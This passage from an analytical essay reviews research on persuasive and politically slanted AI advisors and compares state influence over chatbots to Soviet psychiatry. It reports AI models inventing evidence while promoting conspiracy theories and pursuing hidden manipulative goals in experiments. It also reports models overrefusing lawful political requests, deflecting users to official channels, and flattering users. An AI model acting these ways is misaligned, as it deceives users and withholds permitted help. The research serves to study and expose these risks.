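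Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average when the researchers gave models a participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But an agent that had handled someone's benefit claims for a year would know much more about them than a handful of survey answers reveals, so these results don't settle how persuasive such an agent could be.

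Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. The fact-checking model rated 81% of all the chatbots' claims as accurate, but the figure fell when the chatbots were told to use facts. For the newer version of GPT-4o, it was 62% under those instructions and 78% under others. Making up information does not seem to persuade people more, because telling one model to do so produced more false claims but no more persuasion. The errors seem to result from producing many claims quickly. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

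### Chatbots against expert persuaders

The supply of facts also explains how chatbots beat skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports experiments that matched AI models against several groups of human persuaders. The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI was still 4.6 points more persuasive. It beat members of the public by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9.

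The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Participants could not tell which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as true claims were.

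### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's rating on a survey is easier than getting them to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Anyone who agreed went to a separate website to enter their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who finished. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

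The study found no link between how much a version of the chatbot changed opinions and how many signatures it gathered. The fact-heavy instructions were among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies at getting people to sign, although they still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

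An advisor could therefore influence a public decision without changing anyone's mind. If a government held a consultation on a new airport, its advisor might offer to draft a response for users who sound favourable and give everyone else a general description of the process. An opinion survey would not detect this. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers doubt whether their results would extend to more serious decisions such as vaccination.

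Persuading people to give money is a slightly harder test. In the comparison with expert persuaders, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

Most of this research comes from Britain and the United States, and its results may not hold elsewhere. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, finance and health. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the hidden goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive. The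 control group read information cards that also favoured one side. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between countries and topics. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how much it influenced people, so an inspector could not reliably judge an AI advisor's influence by counting manipulative phrases in its answers.

### True beliefs and false ones

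Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in Science in 2024 that talking with an AI chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about a fifth on average. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, and the chatbot answered that evidence point by point. The reduction was still there two months later. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs were nearly immune to argument.

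Later experiments tested which part of the conversation reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers changed one feature of the dialogue at a time. Only stopping the AI from using evidence and reasoned counterarguments clearly weakened the effect. When they removed the instruction to persuade but kept the facts, belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 11.6 points on a 100-point scale.

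These results suggest that people will give up a false belief when they get good answers to their own reasons for holding it. The same method can also persuade people of false claims, which weakens the argument for public advisors.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue either against it or for it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 when it argued for it. The standard version, with safeguards, had almost the same effects. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, after a conversation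 in which the standard model supplied invented evidence.

Both lines of research used the same kind of dialogue, in which the chatbot responds to a person's reasons with a lot of relevant, confident detail that the person cannot check during the conversation. This technique does not depend on whether the conclusion is true. Whoever writes the instructions chooses which conclusion the chatbot argues for, so a ministry could use the same advisor to correct a rumour about vaccines or to spread one.

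The truth did have some advantages. When the chatbot argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. People were also much more willing to change what they would post on social media after a debunking than after a conversation that promoted the theory. A second conversation that corrected the false claims more than undid the damage, and the participant who had become 99% sure ended at 10%. But the experimenters corrected their own deception straight away, which a government that slanted its advisor's answers would be unlikely to do.

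A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments also helped. It cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory to about 4.6 points and left debunking about as effective as before. In roughly one conversation in seven, the model did not argue for the theory at all. Of four newer models given permission to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory regardless of its instructions, while versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok usually complied.

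The remaining 4.6 points came largely from true statements. The chatbot could still choose suggestive facts and omit context, like the pharmacist who mentions only the benefits of a vaccine. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) isolated this kind of influence with 336 people. Its chatbots all used the same accurate information about American defence spending but framed it around different values, and people's preferred budgets moved in the direction of the frame. Some people whose own values clashed with the frame became more set in their original view. The study is small and covers one subject, but defence spending is closer than conspiracy theories to the questions a government would care about. A rule against false statements protects people less on questions like how much to spend on defence.

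### Whether people see chatbots as neutral

People may be less wary of a chatbot than of a party leaflet, which they know is meant to serve the party's interests. Tormala and Lu found that people were more receptive to messages against their own views if they believed that an AI had written them (described in Stanford, 2025). Participants thought AI was better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants rated the chatbot as about equally unbiased whether it had argued for or against the theory.

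An AI can also lose its perceived neutrality, which makes it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. When participants first saw a short message implying that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it corrected their misconceptions 28% less.

It is less clear that the label "AI" itself makes an advisor more persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally effective whether it identified itself as an AI or as a human. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted their views by about 13 points whether or not they saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. Nearly everyone had already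 realised they were talking to a machine.

A third group in that experiment saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its goal, and the effect fell to 6.3 points. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short warning before the conversation cut persuasion by about 46% in two American studies. By contrast, *Just the Facts* found no clear reduction when researchers told people that the AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory. The content of the warning may explain the difference, since learning that a chatbot was instructed to hide its goal gives people a much better reason to distrust it than learning that it will try to persuade them.

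People can notice a model's political bias and still be influenced by it. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* reports on research in which about half of the people who had talked with a biased model recognised the bias when asked afterwards. They were influenced just as much as those who did not recognise it.

Warnings about intent also do not cover persuasion that nobody intended. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) had people in the United Kingdom talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far, while a control group only recorded their own views (616 participants in total). The researchers told some versions of the model to hold a position but never to persuade, and participants' opinions moved towards that position anyway. Opinions also moved in a pro-feminist direction among people whose chatbot had no assigned position.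 The study covered only one topic, and other models may lean differently. But a model can evidently pass on its own leanings without anyone having decided that it should, much as many Soviet psychiatrists passed on a diagnosis they believed in.

### How long the effects last

Soviet review commissions could not know whether a patient who renounced his views had changed them or only wanted to go home. Researchers who study AI persuasion have a milder version of this problem, since participants may change their ratings out of politeness or because they guess what the experiment is about. One way to check is to ask participants again much later.

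Part of the effect lasts at least a month. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a summary of the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, reports that about a third remained after more than a month. Chen and colleagues found that more than half remained after five weeks.

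The longest follow-up, in September 2026, covered 2,782 of the people whose opinions had been measured in the comparison of AI with expert persuaders, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations had vanished within about four and a half months. The lasting 1.9-point change in opinion is hard to explain by politeness, but it is small.

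Nearly all of these figures describe one conversation, or a few on the same day. People would use a government advisor for years, and later conversations could reinforce earlier ones. It is not yet known whether the effects add up or level off, or whether people become wary. Researchers have begun to collect data on this. In *Talk2AI* (2026), people discussed one topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same model in repeated sessions over four weeks.

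### Outside the survey

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were paid volunteers, and they had to talk to the chatbot for a minimum number of turns to finish the survey. Few people give political arguments that much attention in ordinary life. Chen and colleagues provide some of the only field evidence on this point. They placed an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to chat with a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, only 73 wrote at least two messages, fewer than one in a hundred. The researchers did not measure whether those conversations changed anyone's opinion, so the test shows only how hard it is to get people to talk to such a chatbot.

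Researchers asked twelve academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to real advertising. Their median estimate was about 14%. This is a guess about videos, but it suggests how much a ten-point result might shrink outside a survey.

Competing messages reduce the effects further. Participants in an experiment hear no reply to the chatbot, but in ordinary life they may see a rival advertisement or argue with a relative. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election studies, puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. A government's AI advisor would face less of this competition in a country where the state also controls the press.

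A government advisor would have much less difficulty starting conversations than a campaign does, because people open the advisor for their own purposes. Political questions would still be a small part of what they ask. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of what people ask AI systems, found that political content was a recurring minority of use and that most of it was practical, such as explaining a rule or helping someone deal with an institution. Governments build their advisors to answer these practical questions. A slant in those answers would reach more people than a slant in open political debate, though each answer would probably influence them less.

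In pooled data from four experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Age and political identity made no reliable difference. South Korea wants AI for All to reach people who have used AI very little. If the experimental pattern holds for them, they would be among the easiest to persuade once they came to trust the service.

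## How a government can tilt an advisor's answers

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told a chatbot which side to take. A government could do the same through the system prompt, but a slant can also come from a model's training text, its post-training or the documents it retrieves. These sources differ in how much control a state has over them and how likely outsiders are to notice the slant.

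### The text a model learns from

A government can affect what a model learns without access to the model. Developers collect much of their training text from the open web, where state media publish a great deal, usually for free. If the state also removes criticism of itself, the remaining text becomes even more favourable to it.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this already affects commercial models. Their main case was China. They gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for long passages that overlapped with these articles.

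About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Known government or news sites supplied 12% of the matching documents, so a developer who excluded those sites would still include most of them.

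Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of state media in commercial models. They gave the models the first ten words of twenty-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the general Chinese web. The companies had therefore probably trained their models on state media text.

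The next experiment tested whether state media changes a model's answers. The researchers further trained copies of Llama 2, a freely available model that had seen little Chinese, on different Chinese texts. One copy got the scripted articles, another got unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a third got general web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's politics more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The other texts had weaker effects. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democratic country.

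This experiment probably overstates the effect, because a model is more sensitive to text added at the end of training than to text mixed in from the start. The researchers therefore also tested a finished product, GPT-3.5, by asking it the same political questions in Chinese and in English. They translated each pair of answers into one language and asked nine assistants which was more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. They chose it only about half the time when the questions had nothing to do with China, so the model was not simply more positive in Chinese. Real questions from Chinese users gave a similar pattern when judged by another AI model.

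Finally, the team compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and the researchers accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but together the studies trace the influence from the training text to the answers users receive. The models in the paper are old, but the team found the same pattern when it repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries (*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Good Authority).

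Few users would notice this kind of slant. Someone who asks a question in Vietnamese sees only the Vietnamese answer, and would compare it with an answer in another language only if they knew that language and were suspicious. Developers could make answers agree across languages, for example by translating every question into English internally, but the answers might still be slanted, and users would lose the easiest way to detect it.

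### Small languages

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the web text that developers use comes from state media. Their dataset, published in October 2026, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages. Their definition of state media includes editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, and they label each outlet as independent or controlled.

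State media make up only about 0.2% of the English web text in 2025, but the share of those pages that come from state-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. One reason is that the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled around 2016. The share rose steeply after 2024 because independent publishers, who had good reasons to protect their work, blocked the programs that collect web pages. These figures apply the 2025 labels to all years, and the American agency behind Voice of America had just moved into the controlled category. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

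State media's share is much larger in languages with little text online. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the collection, and 58.5% of those come from outlets under a government's editorial control, so these controlled outlets supply about one Uyghur page in ten. For Belarusian, state media supply 7.8% of pages, about 60% of them from controlled outlets. A high share is not in itself a sign of propaganda, since state media supply 6.8% of Māori pages and all of those come from independent broadcasters.

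In Chinese, where there is far more other text, the share is only 0.2%. Waight and colleagues found 1.64%, but they also counted copies elsewhere, while Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites. The figures for small languages may therefore be too low as well.

These numbers matter most for governments that want a national model. A state that builds an advisor for a small language may have to train it largely on text from its own broadcasters and newspapers. The advisor could then repeat the government's account of events even if no official asked it to.

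### Post-training and refusals

Post-training gives a developer more direct control, and it largely determines which requests a model refuses. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether those refusals follow the priorities of a censoring state. Research on Chinese social media has found that censors often tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts that could lead to collective action.

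The researchers wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some asked for help expressing an opinion and others for help organising people, and some supported the government while others opposed it. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the place names and the word for the government.

Four Chinese models refused 86% of requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. The Chinese model Kimi produced a practical plan when asked for help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the same request used Chinese city names, Kimi refused and pointed the user to official channels.

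Requests to organise people raised the models' refusal rate by 27 percentage points, and opposition to the government raised it by 15. The models refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government, which resembles the censors' concern about any gathering they did not organise themselves. But the models blocked more than the censors did, refusing 42% of requests that criticised the government without calling for action. Three of the four models could correctly label such requests as involving no mobilisation 95% of the time, so the refusals did not come from mistaking criticism for mobilisation.

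When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, 23% of the answers to political requests avoided the task without refusing it, compared with 2% in English. In these answers, the models sent users to official channels or gave heavily qualified help. The coding of the Chinese answers is still preliminary, but the difference is large. An inspector who counted only refusals would think the models were more open in Chinese than they were.

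American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, 23% of the time compared with almost never for other places. The experiment shows that the place named in a request changes the answer, but not why, and the researchers offer three explanations that they cannot separate. Developers may make models refuse too much because the law punishes improper answers more than needless refusals, general safety training may also make models refuse political requests, or the training text may have had an effect. The overall difference in political refusals between Chinese and American models was also uncertain, and it disappeared when two American models were left out.

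Refusals are hard for outsiders to count because only the person who asked sees a chatbot's refusal, whereas researchers can sometimes detect that a censor has deleted a post. If the restriction is in the model itself rather than in the company's website, every copy of the model has it, so a government that builds its advisor on a foreign model may import another state's limits.

### One change to a system prompt

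A change to a chatbot's instructions, called the system prompt, needs no training and takes effect at once for every user. Early on 14 May 2025, California time, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, which answers questions publicly on the social network X. For the rest of that day, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Musk had often made similar claims.

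The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show, asked xAI's Grok whether it was true, and received an answer about attacks on white farmers. According to Newsday (2025), xAI took nearly two days to explain. It said an employee had bypassed its review process to make a change that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company promised tighter checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts. In February, it had already blamed an employee for an instruction that censored criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

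People noticed the May change because Grok gave the same response far too often. Golbeck thought someone had written the response into the system and caused the repetition by mistake. If Grok had given it only to people who asked about South Africa, many would have taken it for the model's ordinary answer.

A second incident followed in July, after xAI instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if there was good evidence for them. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic stereotypes and praise of Hitler, and the company removed the instruction, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. xAI later also blamed a sentence about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, but the software developer Simon Willison could not find it anywhere in the history of the company's published prompts. Because xAI published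 its prompts by hand, the public version did not match what the chatbot was using.

Other companies disclosed less at that time. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their most advanced systems. More people would handle a government advisor's prompt than handled Grok's, including officials, contractors and lawyers, so a lone employee would be less likely to change it. But if those people agreed on an instruction, or their superiors ordered it, it would count as authorised.

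### The documents an advisor retrieves

Some governments limit their advisors to official pages, as Britain does with GOV.UK Chat, mainly to stop the model from inventing rules. This is sensible for questions about procedures, but it works less well for disputes involving the government.

Suppose a father asks an official advisor whether to worry about a waste incinerator planned near his daughter's school. The government's pages give the legal limits on emissions, the results of the environmental assessment and the closing date of the consultation. They do not include the residents' own air measurements or a university study of a similar plant. An advisor limited to these pages could say only true things and still leave out the reasons for the dispute. Links to its sources would let the father check the statements, but not see which sources were missing.

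Li and colleagues asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and varied the documents the models could retrieve. When the models retrieved articles from one claimant's state media, their answers moved towards that country's claim. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which states mostly write for foreigners.

The study also compared the models' English answers with Wikipedia. Retrieving Wikipedia pages improved agreement in seven of eight comparisons, which is unsurprising because Wikipedia was also the standard for a correct answer. Retrieving state media reduced agreement in eight of sixteen comparisons and improved it in two. Giving the models articles from all the claimants made their answers more consistent across languages, but not closer to Wikipedia. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4o, and newer systems may weigh their sources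 better. Borders are also an extreme case, because the governments' accounts directly contradict each other.

The collection of websites an advisor retrieves from is the easiest influence on its answers for a ministry to control, and also the easiest to inspect. The list is short enough to read, so if the ministry publishes it, anyone who knows the subject can see what is missing.

### China's rules on generated content

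A government can also set limits for every company at once. In 2023, China's cyberspace regulator and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. They ban content that could incite people to overthrow the socialist system, damage national unity or undermine social stability. The same article bans discrimination, violence and pornography and requires providers to take steps against false information.

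The stated aims are to promote the healthy development of the technology, protect national security and the public interest, and safeguard citizens' rights. A government may reasonably want chatbots not to spread ethnic hatred, and some of these bans resemble laws in democracies. The political terms are different because they are vague enough to cover peaceful criticism, and the state decides what they mean. Soviet law similarly counted every breach of its political articles as a danger to society.

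The measures also require providers that find illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the matter to the authorities. Services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment before they launch.

Under a 2024 technical document on such assessments, providers have to test their models on questions they should refuse and on questions they should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. The model should refuse no more than 5% of the questions it ought to answer, so the regulator expects it to say something acceptable about these subjects. This may encourage the kind of evasive answer that Liu and colleagues found in Chinese, though their study does not test that.

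The rules remain in force. A revised version of the technical requirements became a national standard in November 2025, and in September 2026 Liu and colleagues still cited the 2023 measures as the source of the political limits on Chinese services.

### Ideological neutrality in American purchasing

The American government has no comparable rules for what chatbots may tell the public. It has instead set conditions on the models it buys. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking", meaning accurate and open about uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers.

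The order's stated reason is that Americans will rely on AI to learn and to follow the news, and that ideology built into a model distorts its answers. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and other historical figures in pictures. The fault was real, and Google suspended Gemini's image feature over errors of this kind. The order attributes such errors to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" and gives no example of bias in the opposite political direction.

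The order's ban does not cover judgments that the user asked for or can readily see, and vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing the system prompt or similar documents. These exceptions are the most useful part of the order because they treat a visible slant as less serious than a hidden one.

In December 2025 the White House budget office's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) set out how agencies must apply the order. They had to put the principles into new contracts and update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. These policies must give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies must ask every vendor for basic documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses. If they think they need more, they can ask about system prompts, content filters, tests for political bias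 and changes made to comply with another government's rules.

This last item would help an agency find out whether a model carried Chinese restrictions, but the list has no matching item for changes the American government requested. The memo also does not require the agency to publish the documents it receives, so citizens using a federal chatbot would have to rely on the agency to notice a slant that might benefit the agency.

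Agencies spent 2026 putting the policy into practice. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions on the principles. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, drafted a standard contract clause on AI. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Around the start of October, the GSA issued a version that officials can use at once, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Some commenters on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Later that month, the Pentagon gave its buyers guidance on the two principles (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).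 The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

The American policy is much milder than the Chinese one. It covers only what the government buys, companies may sell other versions to everyone else, and critics can attack it in public and in court. But an official still decides whether a model is neutral, and a vendor that refuses to correct a fault can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system. A company that wants federal business therefore has a reason to guess what the current administration would call ideological. Its guess could shape the version everyone uses, because maintaining two models costs more than maintaining one.

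### Tilt that nobody intended

Much of the slant in current models is probably unintentional. Waight and colleagues believe that state media has so far influenced commercial models indirectly and unintentionally. They have no evidence that governments tried to cause this, though they expect some to try now that the effect is known.

Democracies produce unintended slants too. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined the training data of three families of open models. Most documents had no clear political leaning. Among the rest, there were between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, depending on the dataset. On eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the positions in the data correlated strongly with the models' positions (0.88). AI models classified the documents, and a correlation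 across only eight issues can't prove that the data caused the models' positions. But it suggests that a developer could produce a left-leaning advisor just by training it on what is on the web.

The American order would not clearly cover such a model, because its neutrality rule forbids developers from *intentionally* encoding judgments, and nobody did so here. The truth-seeking rule could apply to factual errors that result from the slant, but it would help little with questions like how generous a pension should be.

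A slant can also be only partly intended. In July 2025 xAI told Grok to be less cautious, but it presumably did not want the praise of Hitler that followed. Chinese developers may refuse harmless criticism because they are unsure where the legal limit is, without any official asking them to. By Yakov Landau's account, the Serbsky Institute similarly understood what the KGB wanted without being told. A state can get the slant it wants without ordering it, by punishing mistakes in one direction and overlooking mistakes in the other.

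Deliberate steering usually leaves a record, such as an altered prompt, a contract clause or a message to the supplier, which a court or journalist may later obtain. Because an unintended slant, like a sincere misdiagnosis, leaves no such record, investigators have to look for it by comparing many answers, for example to the same question asked in different languages, about different countries or of different models. The studies of Chinese state media and of refusals both used this method, which did not require the companies' cooperation.

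An unintended slant can also become intended over time. Suppose auditors tell a ministry that its advisor describes the government's record more favorably in one official language than in another. If the ministry leaves the difference in place because it prefers the more favorable version, the slant has become a policy, even though nobody wrote an instruction.

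## Which parts of the comparison hold

A government AI advisor has some of the features that made Soviet psychiatry useful for repression but lacks others. The best evidence from a working service comes from America.gov, a chatbot for questions about federal information and services that President Trump launched on 29 September 2026. Reporters soon tested it on the subjects where Trump's claims are weakest.

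### Part by part

Soviet psychiatrists could stretch the diagnosis of sluggish schizophrenia to cover a letter proposing a reform. Terms used to restrict what an AI advisor may say, such as "misinformation", "extremism" and "unhealthy belief", can stretch in a similar way because they have no fixed limits. On its first day, America.gov told users that official assessments of the 2020 election, which Trump wrongly claims to have won, had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a day later it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections". *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) describes similar refusals about the 2021 attack on the Capitol and Barack Obama's birthplace. A president's birthplace is a matter of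 public record, so "political commentary" had become a very broad term.

Outsiders do not know why this happened. By the time Lotz's article appeared, the original kind of answer had returned. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested that such questions may be so close to the limit of what the model treats as political that chance decides how it classifies them. The service also runs on two models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Whatever the cause, government advisors already use elastic categories. But unlike the Soviet doctors, who applied their category to a person who then lost years of freedom, America.gov applied its category to a question. An advisor that remembers its users could label people too, for instance as drifting towards extremism, though none of the services described here is known to do so.

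The Soviet state also permitted only one school of psychiatry. Nothing like that exists for AI advisors in South Korea, Britain or the United States, where people can ask a rival chatbot or a human expert. China comes closest, because the same political limits apply to every chatbot that companies offer to the public there. Within one conversation, though, users everywhere get only one chatbot's answers. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbots, argues that one polished answer in an authoritative tone leaves out conflicting explanations and can narrow what people believe. One of its examples is Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, which declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English.

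Government AI programmes almost certainly have staff who believe they are helping, and usually they are right. The officials behind AI for All want older and poorer South Koreans to have the AI services that richer people already pay for. Their good intentions are no evidence of a slant, but they would not prevent one either, as the Soviet doctors who sincerely diagnosed dissidents show. An engineer's judgement affects more people than a Soviet psychiatrist's did, because a badly worded instruction reaches every user, whereas signing or refusing a diagnosis affected one patient. But a colleague who spots the mistake can also correct it for every user the same day.

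Soviet psychiatrists counted a patient's protest as a symptom. No government AI advisor is known to treat objections this way. Chatbots tend instead to agree too readily. According to research that Ghosh and colleagues review, flattering chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50% more often than other people do. The nearest equivalent to the Soviet practice is the persuading chatbot in the experiments, which asked for a person's reasons and built its next argument around them. But that chatbot answered the person's objection, whereas the hospital in Leningrad never answered Pyotr Lysak's daily complaints.

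Soviet police knew who was on the psychiatric register. Police could also gain access to an advisor's records, but no case has been reported among the services described here. AsiaOne reports that in South Korea the companies will hold the data, but the service will detect where its users are. A person who asks about asylum rules, a strike and a lawyer in the same week has told the advisor more than most people would tell an official. Fear of the police could also change what people ask, much as a patient may keep quiet in front of a nurse who can make a Prevent referral.

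Hospital confinement looked gentler than a labour camp, which helped the Soviet authorities deny that they were repressing anyone. Slanted advice from an AI would be even harder to notice. Grigorenko's wife knew that he was missing, but a relative would not notice that someone had received a slanted answer. People noticed the refusals on America.gov because the chatbot's answer changed overnight to an obvious refusal. If it had moved gradually towards saying that historians still disagree about the 2020 election, people would have had no clear moment to object.

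### What an advisor cannot do

The Soviet authorities held at least hundreds of sane people in psychiatric hospitals, and probably thousands, and staff gave many of them drugs that caused pain or fever. An AI advisor can only talk, and someone who rejects what it says keeps their job, their home and their freedom. Bonnie condemns psychiatric confinement partly because it uses the powers of medicine to punish people, and an advisor has no such powers. However many slanted answers about pensions a chatbot gives, they do not amount to four years in a special psychiatric hospital, so it would be wrong, and unfair to the people who were confined, to call a slanted chatbot psychiatric abuse.

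Users can also leave a government's chatbot for another one. This protects them more than any rule, and some people already seem to be turning to foreign chatbots. In the conversations analysed in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, political content made up 4.0% of ChatGPT use in countries rated not free and 3.1% in free ones. The difference is small and could reflect who manages to get access, but it fits the idea that people use a foreign chatbot when local information is poor. To keep users from leaving, a state would have to block such services.

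An advisor is harder to leave when people also use it to complete tasks. The next version of America.gov, due in early 2027, will let people complete forms and applications for many agencies in one place, including those for enrolling in Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. People who have not noticed a slant in its advice will then have even less reason to go elsewhere.

Anyone can copy an AI advisor's answers and test them. The Soviet Union was confining dissidents to psychiatric hospitals on political grounds by about 1960, but foreign psychiatrists did not get photocopied case files until 1971. Outsiders took a day to collect comparable evidence on America.gov. Reporters in several states compared replies, Senator Adam Schiff posted a screenshot, and the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that the answers generally followed government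 records even when these contradicted the administration.

This kind of testing has limits. At about the same time one morning, a reporter in one state got a refusal while a colleague in Arkansas got the election result, so one person's screenshot proves little about what others see. Advisors that tailor answers to each user will make this worse. Testing also doesn't show why an advisor gives a particular answer. The General Services Administration did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the chatbot's guardrails, and the chatbot itself would not reveal its instructions. In a 2026 poll of 1,036 Americans, only 20% said it was easy to check whether AI-generated information was accurate (AP-NORC, *State of the Facts 2026*, 2026). The work would therefore fall to journalists and researchers, and South Korea has yet to build the capacity to evaluate how its new systems affect public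 services (Haggard, *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, 2026).

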